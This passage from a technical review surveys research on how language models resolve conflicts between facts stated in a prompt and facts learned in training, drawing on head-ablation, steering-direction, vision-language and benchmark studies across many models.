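Those last two heads attended mainly to "Google", not to "iPhone" as one would expect if they were recalling "Apple". Each lowered the logit for "Google" by about 1.1, more than any other head in the network, and their contribution to "Apple" was below average for their layers. McDougall and colleagues had already identified the same two heads in 2023 as suppressors of copying.

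Ortu and colleagues then disabled both heads, which reduced the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the last position's attention weight on the false answer by five, in these two heads only, raised the share from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Multipliers of 2, 10 and 100 did no better, so stronger suppression by these heads did not correct the remaining half of the cases.

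In the invented example, heads of this kind might lower London's logit by 2. London would then trail Warsaw by 1 logit and get a probability of 27%, the same as when recall rose from 3 to 5. A model that keeps to Warsaw may recall Warsaw strongly or suppress London strongly, and the two can't be told apart from its reply alone. A head may also attend strongly to a word in the passage without supporting that word as an answer.

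### Memory heads and context heads

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* gave the two groups of heads their usual names. Memory heads promote the answer from the weights, and context heads promote the answer from the prompt. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about France's capital.

The researchers first stopped the last position from attending to chosen words, nine layers at a time, in cases where GPT-2 XL gave the memorised capital instead of the false one in the passage. Blocking attention to the false city made the memorised capital more probable, as the additive picture predicts. Blocking attention to the country's name in the passage made the memorised capital less probable. Recall therefore drew on the country's name in the passage as well as in the question, a possibility that the experiments of Wadhwa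 and colleagues had left open. By naming the country, a passage can help the model recall the answer that the passage contradicts.

They also gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about the capital, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. In these cases, the last position copied the capital from the true sentence and no longer drew it from the country's name. So an answer that matches what the model learned in training may still be copied from the prompt, and the weights may affect only which sentence the model copies. The true sentence came first in these prompts, which may explain part of the preference.

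The researchers looked for individual heads by using gradients to estimate how much each answer depended on each head, then taking the difference between the two estimates. They chose which heads to remove using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one head's effect while limiting interference from the others. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of answers that gave the memorised capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share that gave the capital from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

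This strongly supports the additive picture. Removing the push on one side left the push on the other, which usually decided the answer. The heads were also specific enough for the effect to work in both directions. But they were selected using questions about capitals that all had the same kind of conflict, a single false sentence before the question.

### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared that kind of conflict with a harder one, the coherent conflict, which supports the false capital with a paragraph of fluent, persuasive text, often written by a model such as GPT-4. They also included prompts with no conflict. Most of their analysis used world capitals and one model, Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters.

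Researchers set the output of one layer at a time to zero and measured the probability of the memorised capital. When the prompt did not contradict the memorised answer, removing almost any layer lowered this probability. When one false sentence contradicted it, removing some layers raised the probability and removing others lowered it. When a coherent paragraph contradicted it, removing almost any layer raised the probability. None of the 26 layers, when removed entirely, raised the probability in all three conditions. Removing only the attention output did so for six layers, and removing only the MLP output did so for one.

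Part of this pattern may arise because the memorised capital starts with a probability of only about 0.03 after the coherent paragraph, so it has little room to fall, and almost any damage that disrupts reading of the prompt will raise it. The results for single heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after one false sentence, by between 0.11 and 0.18. After a coherent paragraph, removing two of them still increased that probability, by 0.04 and 0.08. Removing the other two decreased it by 0.17 and 0.13 and made the memorised capital more likely, so those heads now supported the prompt's answer instead of working against it.

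Li and colleagues call these four heads "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would normally be called a memory head. The choice of name does not affect the reversal.

They also tested whether the effects of removing several heads add up. Using coherent conflicts, they ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the memorised capital, then removed them in groups.

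| Heads removed | Probability of the memorised capital | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | – |
| Top 1 | 0.12 | +1.5 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 | +2.3 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 | +1.7 |

Effects that add in logits need not add in probabilities, because the conversion between them is nonlinear. The last column therefore gives the change in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which is closer to the scale on which effects would add. This change is still lower with ten heads removed than with three. If every head made a fixed contribution, and each removal on its own favoured the memorised capital, removing more heads could not make that capital less likely relative to the prompt's answer. Some of the lost probability may have gone to answers other than these two, since removing ten heads can damage a model in other ways.

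Li and colleagues prefer the explanation that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Removing an early head changes the input to every later one, and a later head may then push in a different direction. They describe the result as a superposition of contextual information and memory in the same heads. They also show, in a simplified theoretical model, that such heads can exist and that ordinary training encourages them.

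The earlier pruning results are compatible with this. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* reports that pruning worked across models, relations and even passages GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short documents, so some heads evidently have fairly stable roles. One can still add up what each head wrote in a single run, but those figures do not reliably predict what happens when someone changes the prompt or removes several heads at once.

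### A direction that switches the answer

If late heads can promote either answer, something earlier may determine which one they promote. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. When the context conflicts with what a model recalls, it is unclear which answer the user wants, so they added an instruction either to ignore the context or to consider only the context. They gave the model both versions of each prompt, with the same passage and question. Their measure, pair accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly.

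They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 such examples, taken from a dataset with 23 types of fact, until its pair accuracy reached at least 90%. To find the relevant layers, they patched attention outputs at the last position from one version of a prompt into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 of the model's 32 layers was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

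These layers more likely carried only information about which source to use than the answer itself. When the patch switched the model to the prompt's answer, that answer remained improbable at intermediate layers until after layer 24. Different layers brought in the memorised answer and the prompt's answer, but neither answer came through properly without layer 24. Minder and colleagues hypothesise that this layer loads one answer or the other, depending on a signal already present in the residual stream. If so, it would behave like the components Li and colleagues observed in Gemma, which promote different answers depending on their input.

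To isolate the signal, they searched for a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16. Let h be the vector at the last position under one instruction and h′ the vector under the other. They replaced only the part of h that lies along u:

h_new = h − u(uᵀh) + u(uᵀh′).

They kept the model's weights frozen and adjusted u until this replacement made the model give the answer that the other instruction called for. The replacement left the part of the vector at right angles to u unchanged, including any information there about the country or the question.

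They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u by hand:

h_new = h − u(uᵀh) + c·u,

with c = 6 for the prompt's answer and c = −6 for the memorised one. For "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", the first setting should produce London and the second Paris. Pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% when the same model received the instruction in words. One number in one layer therefore recovered most of the effect of the instruction.

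The direction also worked in related models that were not used to find it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the fine-tuning, it gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far above what that model achieved when told in words which source to use. In the base model, which has no instruction training, it worked well when the prompt included ten worked examples, but pair accuracy was 0% without them. It had relatively little effect in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because that model's weights were furthest from those of the model in which the direction was found.

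The direction did not transfer beyond its model family. Minder and colleagues also found directions in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 9B, but they had to learn a new one for each. The values of c also differed. For Gemma, c was −100 for memory and 150 for the prompt, and for Mistral the signs were the opposite of Llama's. These results suggest that several models have a similar control, but they don't show that the models share a direction.

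### The choice itself or obedience to an instruction?

A direction found by contrasting two instructions may represent only those instructions. Setting c = −6 might have the same effect as adding "ignore the context" to the prompt. If so, the result would show how the model follows an instruction, but not what determines its answer when a user supplies a passage and asks a question without saying which source to use.

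Two results count against the narrowest form of this worry. The direction worked when the prompt contained no instruction, and it worked in a model that had never been fine-tuned on the task. That model also did much better when the experimenters set the direction than when they instructed it in words, which suggests that the later layers could use the signal even though the model was poor at producing it from an instruction. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated at 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions placed the values along u.

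But these results show only what the direction can do when someone sets it, or how it behaves when an instruction is present. Testing whether it is part of the ordinary choice would require prompts without an instruction, such as the bare Poland conflict. The direction would be part of that choice if the value along u differed between the prompts the model answers with Warsaw and those it answers with London, and if holding that value constant removed the difference in answers. The correlation of 0.908 compares versions of a model, so it does not test this. Minder and colleagues also leave for future work whether the direction affects instruction-following more generally. If it did, that would support the obedience reading.

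Their conclusion that a single fundamental subspace governs how models choose is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The evidence shows a control that later layers respond to and that can switch many answers. This control worked best when the passage stated the answer outright. In one of their arithmetic tests, the model is told that 5 = 9 and asked for (5 + 1)/2, so it has to work out that the answer is 5 instead of 3. Models were generally worse at following the context in such cases than when it gave the result directly.

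### When the preference becomes visible

Using the logit lens on GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues found that the logits of both answers at the last position rise through the network, from below 1 to about 15. The false answer's logit starts to clearly exceed the other's only after the fifth of the twelve layers. This is consistent with Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that the two answers separate late across model families.

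Logit lens readings show when a word becomes recognisable in the internal state, which may be after the network has settled which source to use. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the instruction had taken effect by layer 16, but the prompt's answer was hardly readable before layer 24. The preference was therefore present for about eight layers in a form that did not yet identify a city, and the logit lens alone would have dated the decision too late.

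### When the question shows a picture instead of a name

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, September 2026) gives causal evidence that a passage can weaken recall as well as encourage copying. This conflicts with the additive picture, which treats recall and copying as separate influences, so that a passage about London should leave the recalled answer, Warsaw, with as much support as before. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They gave the models a false statement in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked a question that referred to the tower either by name or with a photograph. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the fact when there was no conflict.

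The table gives the percentage of memorised answers for two of the eight relations they tested.

| Model | Country of a building: name | Country of a building: picture | Artist of a work: name | Artist of a work: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1 | 98.3 | 37.4 | 84.7 |
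| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9 | 83.4 | 24.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 |

Six of the seven models answered from memory more often when the question included a picture. But in most models the picture made almost no difference to questions about birth years, and in Gemma-3-27B it made little or no difference for any relation.

To find the cause, the researchers tested the smallest model of each family on the three relations with the largest gaps. They first disabled MLP layers, five at a time, at the positions of the name or picture. This made the memorised answer much less likely for pictures but changed little for names, so the MLP layers were evidently supplying the fact for pictures and contributing less for names.

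To test whether recall from a name is simply weaker to begin with, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the name's positions from attending to the false statement in the early layers. The model then shifted strongly towards the memorised answer, so the MLP layers could recall the fact from the name well enough when the statement did not reach it. When the researchers kept attention blocked but restored the MLP outputs from a run without the block, most of the shift disappeared. The statement had therefore acted mainly by changing what the later MLP layers added. With pictures, blocking attention made only a small difference.

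In the invented example, the passage gives London 4 logits and, by reaching the second "Poland" early, may also reduce Warsaw's lead from 3 to, say, 1. London would then be ahead by 3 instead of 1, with 95% of the shared probability instead of 73%. No one has measured these numbers for the Poland prompt, but they show why adding the effect of copying to the effect recall has on its own can give the wrong total.

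Paraselli and colleagues suggest that a picture escapes this effect because a model needs more layers to turn it into something that matches a name in the text, and by then the MLP layers have already added the fact. They tested this by taking the picture's vectors from a late layer, in a run without the false statement, and inserting them at the first layer, so that the picture entered the network already processed. Memorised answers became less frequent in all three models and fell close to the rate for names.

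A further test put the picture in the context, with a statement such as "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". When the question used the name, memorised answers became more frequent, as expected if the model recognised the subject of the statement too late. When the question showed the same photograph as the context, they became less frequent and approached the rate for names. A different photograph of the same subject had a weaker effect. The frequency of memorised answers therefore seems to depend on how early the network can match the subject of the question to the subject of the passage. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering did not reliably help. The gap between names and pictures shrank by 11 percentage points in Gemma but stayed at 27 points or more in the other two models.

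### Causal evidence and model size

The interventions differ in what they changed and in the models they used.

| Causal result | Source | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the prompt's answer can suppress it and so favour the memorised one | Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small (0.1 billion parameters) and Pythia-6.9B |
| Removing selected heads shifts answers towards either source after one false sentence | *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* | Eight models, 1.3 to 13 billion |
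| Removing the same head can favour opposite answers in different conflicts | Li and colleagues | Gemma, about 2 billion |
| Setting one direction can switch the source without an instruction | Minder and colleagues | Three model families, 7 to 9 billion |
| A false statement can weaken recall from a name in the MLP layers | Paraselli and colleagues | Three vision-language models, 7 to 12 billion |

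All of these interventions used models with public weights and at most 13 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger models. In the picture study, showing Gemma-3-12B a building instead of naming it raised the share of memorised answers about the building's country by 81 percentage points, but this difference disappeared in Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from the same family. No single experiment tested suppression, role changes and the direction together in the same model, so it remains open whether they are parts of one process.

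## When do models follow the prompt, and when do they keep to what they learned?

Researchers can push a model from relying on the prompt to relying on what it learned, or the reverse, by removing attention heads or setting a direction. Two influential studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about how often models follow the prompt without such interference.

### Edited passages and freshly written ones

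In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, models often kept the learned answer. The researchers trained T5, a model that reads a question with a passage and writes out an answer, on Natural Questions, a large set of questions from real users. They then gave it passages in which another name replaced the answer. One such passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still named Germany as the opponent. Counting only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, they measured the memorization ratio,

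M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. Third answers drop out of the ratio.

The model gave the original answer in up to 20% of conflicts, and a version trained on questions about news articles gave it in up to 75%. The substitute answer rarely made up more than half of the replies. On questions close to the training data, M rose from under 15% in the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion).

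Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that eight later models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were much more likely to follow the passage. They asked each model a question with no passage and had it write down the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer, such as one describing Néma as the seat of the French government. They kept only cases in which both texts clearly supported their answers and the model repeated its own answer when shown its background text. The model then chose between its memorised answer, the new passage's answer and "uncertain".

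When two such passages contradicted the memorised answer, M ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, M stayed below 20% for six of the eight models but reached 44.9% for Vicuna-7B.

How the researchers made the false passages explains part of the gap. Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages made the older way, by editing names. When one edited sentence called London the capital of the USA and also mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Although told to answer from the evidence, the models kept to what they had learned far more often with edited passages than with newly written ones.

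Xie and colleagues attribute this to coherence, but the two kinds of passage also differ in other ways. A freshly written passage repeats its claim and gives reasons for it, while an edited one still contains clues to the old answer. A mention of the Washington Monument may help a model recall Washington, just as the name of a country in a false sentence helped GPT-2 XL recall its capital. The comparison shows that the way a passage is constructed matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fluency alone.

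Training also explains some of the memorization. The T5 model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on the questions it was trained on and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with unseen answers. Most of the memorization therefore involved answers the model had been trained to give. This setup differs from giving a general model a question and a passage in one prompt. The edits also made some passages less clear, as human readers found the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

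The model relied on its memory even more when the substitute was the wrong type of answer. When a name replaced a date or a number in passages for familiar questions, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

### When some of the evidence agrees

Search systems usually supply several passages, and a model can be much more likely to keep its remembered answer when even one of them supports it. On PopQA, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9% when both passages contradicted its answer and 65.4% when one supported it and one contradicted it. With three passages, the ratio was 50.3% when one supported the answer and 91.0% when two did, with the rest contradicting it.

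Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the model could be copying the memorised answer from the agreeing passage, as GPT-2 XL did when it was given both a true and a false sentence about a capital. The tested model also wrote the agreeing passage itself, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing one, so for most models the agreeing text may have been closer to what they would write.

The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the agreeing passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first, so it favoured the passage it read last. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two percentage points. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models also tended to give the original answer when only some of the retrieved passages contained the substitution. When every passage contained it, memorization was still 2 to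 15%.

### How far can context move the answer?

A memorization ratio counts replies, whereas the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, described earlier, also registers a partial shift in the answer distribution. Their susceptibility score describes the question instead of the passage. Write ψ(c, q) for the persuasion score of a passage c on a question q, and p(c) for the probability that the model sees that passage. Susceptibility is then the average persuasion score over the contexts a model might see:

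χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q).

If the persuasion score uses the model's average answer distribution over those contexts as its baseline, χ equals the mutual information between context and answer. It then measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. For a single passage, as in the earlier Warsaw example, the distribution for the bare question can serve as the baseline, but χ equals the mutual information only when the baseline is the average distribution.

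Suppose a model is equally likely to be given a passage naming Warsaw or one naming London, and assigns probability only to these two cities. The probabilities below are invented.

| Subject of the question | p(Warsaw) after the Warsaw passage | p(Warsaw) after the London passage | Average p(Warsaw) | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Velmora | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

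For Poland, the two passages have persuasion scores of 0.11 and 0.06, which average about 0.09. For the invented country, each passage scores 0.49. With two equally likely passages, the maximum score is ln 2, or about 0.69, which a model would reach if the passage completely determined its answer.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six Pythia models, using 600 contexts for each of 122 types of fact. For 95 to 100% of the open questions, depending on the model, a context that mentioned the question's subject was more persuasive than one that did not. Adding "Definitely" to a context made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. Negating a context had no consistent effect.

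Pythia-6.9B's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. The decline was clearer in the highest scores, since rare pairs could score high or low but very common pairs seldom scored high.

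A passage's persuasion score rises when the passage moves the model towards any answer, so a high score does not mean that the model accepted the passage. Passages that led Pythia-6.9B to give their answer had significantly higher scores than other passages for only 59% of open questions and 34% of yes-or-no questions.

### Facts that change

Training text mostly gives one answer for the capital of Poland but many for the world champions in football. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such variety makes a model easier to correct. They called a fact static if nobody had edited its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and temporal if the entry had more than one edit. They also took disputed facts from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes.

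Three instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters answered each question first without a passage and then with one from Wikipedia. The passage was either the original or an edited version that replaced the answer with a similar name. A model counted as persuaded if it switched to the passage's answer after giving a different one without the passage. It counted as stubborn if it repeated its first answer when the passage contradicted it.

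| Model | Persuaded: static | Persuaded: temporal | Persuaded: disputed | Stubborn: static | Stubborn: temporal | Stubborn: disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 6.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Passages corrected static facts most often and had the least success with the facts most likely to be out of date, although one might expect a model to accept new text readily when it is uncertain.

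With a passage, Llama-2 gave the stated answer to about 85% of static questions but only 66% of temporal ones. It repeated its answer from memory on 6% of static and 9% of temporal questions, so memory wasn't the main obstacle. Most of the roughly 19-point gap must come from replies that gave some other answer. Without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13% of these questions correctly, so few cases tested a well-learned fact against a false passage.

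Marjanović and colleagues also measured persuasion with a variant of Du's score that compares whole sampled answers instead of first tokens. In Llama-2, this score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and only 0.10 with the popularity of the subject. It did not correlate with the variety in the model's closed-book answers. A regression on all their predictors explained about 14% of the variation in the score. The number of edits therefore predicts which passages a model will follow, but only weakly.

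### One false sentence in three situations

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that studies disagree because they mix three situations: a model sees only a contradicting document, it has already committed to an answer, or the task specifies which source to trust. The study put 450 PopQA questions to five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. It split the questions' subjects into three equal groups, from obscure to well known, by monthly Wikipedia page views. Each false sentence gave a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as a different director's name for a question about who directed a film.

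Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of commitment by putting the model's own closed-book answer into the conversation as its previous reply. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. In a separate test on 100 of the questions, prompts instructed the models to use either only the document or only their own knowledge. Models told to use only the document followed it in every case counted in the pooled results.

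The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence in the other conditions.

| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: well known | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: well known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
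| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

A single unsupported sentence changed most answers, so these models did not need a fluent passage to follow the prompt. This suggests that the leftover clues in edited passages may matter more than the lack of supporting detail. The study doesn't test this, because it never compares an edited passage with a fluent one on the same question.

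#### The effect of an earlier answer

When the false sentence came after an earlier answer, four of the five models resisted it much more on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40%. Gemini's effect was in the same range but was no longer statistically significant when the analysis counted replies that matched neither answer as a third outcome.

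Some models followed the false sentence more often when a single message included their earlier answer than when that answer appeared in the conversation as their own reply. GPT-5.5 followed it 98.2% of the time in the first case and 84.0% in the second, and DeepSeek 80.2% and 53.4%. Llama did not show this pattern, with rates of 70.0% and 72.5%.

Jeripity Venkata attributes these differences to the structure of the conversation alone. But only the version with a previous reply warned the model that a new source disagreed. A model might resist the new source because it tends to repeat its earlier answer, or because the warning drew attention to the conflict, and the design can't separate these two explanations.

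About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies matched neither candidate, so its low figures after commitment also do not mean that it always kept its own answer. Models resisted some other alternatives because they were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, the difference between obscure and well-known subjects shrank but remained significant.

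The study found no effect of Wikidata edits, which appears to conflict with the findings of Marjanović and colleagues. However, it counted edits to a subject's whole entry instead of edits to the specific fact, and most PopQA facts, such as who directed a film, don't change. The result therefore provides little evidence about facts that do change.

#### The effect of an instruction

The instruction had the largest effect in the study. The message instructing models to use their own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so a developer who only names the preferred source may see a smaller change.

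According to Jeripity Venkata, *Task Matters* found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks calling for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible false passage was present. If that summary is right, a false passage can mislead a model even when the task calls for memory. *Task Matters* also concludes that methods that increase reliance on the passage, such as restating it, can help when the answer should come from the passage and do harm when it should come from memory.

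The size of the effect in Jeripity Venkata's study is also less certain than the table suggests. The study's breakdown by popularity implies that GPT-5.5 followed the document in 5 of 100 cases, but the pooled rate is 6.1%. The pooled rate may exclude 18 replies that matched neither answer, since 5 out of 82 is 6.1%. Similar exclusions would reproduce the pooled rates of all five models, with 49 replies excluded for Gemini. A low rate of following the document therefore does not show that the model recalled its earlier answer. The scoring may add to this problem because it matches words of at least six characters and can miss short surnames.

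#### How reliable is the study?

The paper's sole author is Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher. The paper contains other inconsistencies. Its discussion of safety reports a rate of 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on well-known facts after commitment, but in the results table that rate is 71.0%, and 94.6% is the rate for obscure facts. The figures in the results section agree with the table.

The bibliography also mistakenly lists a work by "Augenstein et al." under the identifier of Xie and colleagues' paper, and the text credits Augenstein with findings that Xie and colleagues reported. One of the four contradictions that the framework is meant to resolve is therefore between two experiments in the same paper. These mistakes do not alter the models' replies, but the counts still need independent checking because Jeripity Venkata promises to release the raw replies only on publication.

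### The same conflict in 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues tested fewer situations but many more models, all with public weights and at most 32 billion parameters. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, the share of replies that followed the prompt ranged from 39% to 94%, averaged over six kinds of fact, a wider range than Jeripity Venkata found. Fouilhé and colleagues used different models and facts, and they also gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive.

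**Model size.** Larger models gave memorised answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all models and facts. This is partly because the smallest models had not memorised an answer for some facts. The trend was strong in the base versions of Qwen3, weak for capitals in its post-trained versions, and reversed for company headquarters in Pythia.

Of the 31 models, 17 clearly gave more memorised answers for countries with more common names. When the prompt conflicted with what it had learned, Pythia-12B gave the true capital 10.9% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% for the most common tenth. The rate did not rise for Qwen3-32B (11.4% and 9.3%) or Qwen3-14B (2.4% and 0.3%).

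Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries well enough that frequency stops mattering. They measure frequency by how often a country's name appears in a general collection of text, which may not match what Qwen3 saw in training. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised answer with this wording, so there was little variation for frequency to explain.

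Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, had no consistent effect on how often models gave memorised answers. On average, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version. On book authors, it lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. Post-training therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to follow its prompt. The test also allowed only ten tokens of output, so the reasoning models couldn't work through the conflict between the prompt and what they had learned before answering.

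All 31 models followed the prompt more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the false sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B rose from 39% to 97%, while GPT-2 XL, already at 93%, rose by only one point. This is stronger evidence that supporting text has an effect than the comparison by Xie and colleagues, because the bare sentence contains no leftover clues such as the Washington Monument. The passage still differs from the sentence in length and repetition as well as coherence.

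Repetition alone had a large effect on the Pythia models. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, every model chose it in 85 to 97% of cases.

#### Filler and position

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The effect was inconsistent in other model families, where the same filler lowered the share by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and 38.8 points in the base version of Ministral-3-3B, but raised it by 22.8 points in Ministral-3-8B Reasoning.

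The position of the false statement also had an unexpected effect. When the filler came before the statement, so that the statement stood directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B followed it in only 40.7% of cases. If the model simply copied the most recent match, it should have followed the statement more often in this position. Nearly all Pythia models followed the false statement less often when the filler listed the capitals of other countries, which is less surprising because that filler supplied competing statements in the same form.

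#### Wording

A false statement can also influence the answer when the prompt denies it. When the prompt said that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-160M still preferred the named city 97% of the time. Pythia-12B preferred it 9% of the time, compared with 51% when the prompt said that the capital is London, so the larger model made much more use of the negation.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. The study's abstract gives a maximum of 80 percentage points and the body gives 95, but the figures appear to describe different tests. In Pythia, changing the wording could move the share of answers that followed the false statement by 80 points or more, both with and without the filler. The 95-point figure is for memorised answers without filler, and is the gap described earlier between Qwen3-14B's replies to the question-and-answer format and to the "Of course" prompt.

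Other models are also sensitive to wording. Across five wordings, the share of memorised answers varied by 92.7 to 95.0 percentage points in the four largest post-trained Qwen3 models and by 89.8 points in Pythia-12B, but by only 6.6 to 16.4 points in GPT-2. A claim that one model follows its prompt more than another therefore needs evidence from several wordings, because a different wording could reverse the order.

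### From test prompts to real documents

Most of these tests use a false statement that researchers wrote to contradict an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, where they may be relevant, irrelevant, outdated or incomplete. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) therefore introduced DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of claims and evidence. The claims came from seven fact-checking sources and the evidence from automated web searches. Human annotators recorded whether each piece of evidence was relevant and its stance on the claim.

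Augenstein's group found that models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, perhaps because it is direct and assertive, as well as evidence published after the claim and text that resembled the question. Models were less faithful to long documents, and no single property reliably predicted when they would fail to use a document.

These findings suggest that artificial tests can either overstate or understate how often models follow the supplied text. A sentence like "The capital of Poland is London" should be unusually easy for a model to use because it is short and nearly repeats the question. But Augenstein reports that artificial tests exaggerate how often models depart from the supplied text. The controlled studies are still useful for identifying what can change an answer, even if their rates do not carry over to a working search system.

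The kind of task matters for real evidence too. In later work from the same group, when models checked claims, conflicts between the supplied text and what they had learned often pushed them towards the text. The models relied more on memory for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer.

CUB, a benchmark from the group, compares methods for making models use context well. Larger models did better on average, although a smaller model with its best-suited method could outperform them. This is consistent with the finding that larger models more often kept to the true capital, because that test counted accepting a false sentence about Warsaw as following the prompt, whereas CUB rewards the use of helpful evidence.

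Benchmarks that check whether a document supports an answer don't show whether the model used the document, because a model can give a supported answer from memory. Automatic grading can add another error. *Task Matters* warns that a model acting as a judge may be biased by what it learned in training, so it could mark down an answer that faithfully repeats a passage the judge would contradict.

### The factors compared

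The strengths below come from different models and measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Factor | Direction | Strength | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent passage instead of one sentence | Towards the prompt | Median rise of 19 points in 31 models (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Rise of only 1 point in some GPT-2 models, which already followed the sentence |
| Clues to the old answer in an edited passage | Towards memory, probably | Much more memory use than with fresh passages (Xie and colleagues) | T5's ratio was only 1.5% for answers absent from its training questions |
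| An agreeing passage beside a contradicting one | Towards memory | GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%, against 8.9% with two contradicting passages (Xie and colleagues) | PaLM 2 stayed at 15.8% with one passage in agreement and two against |
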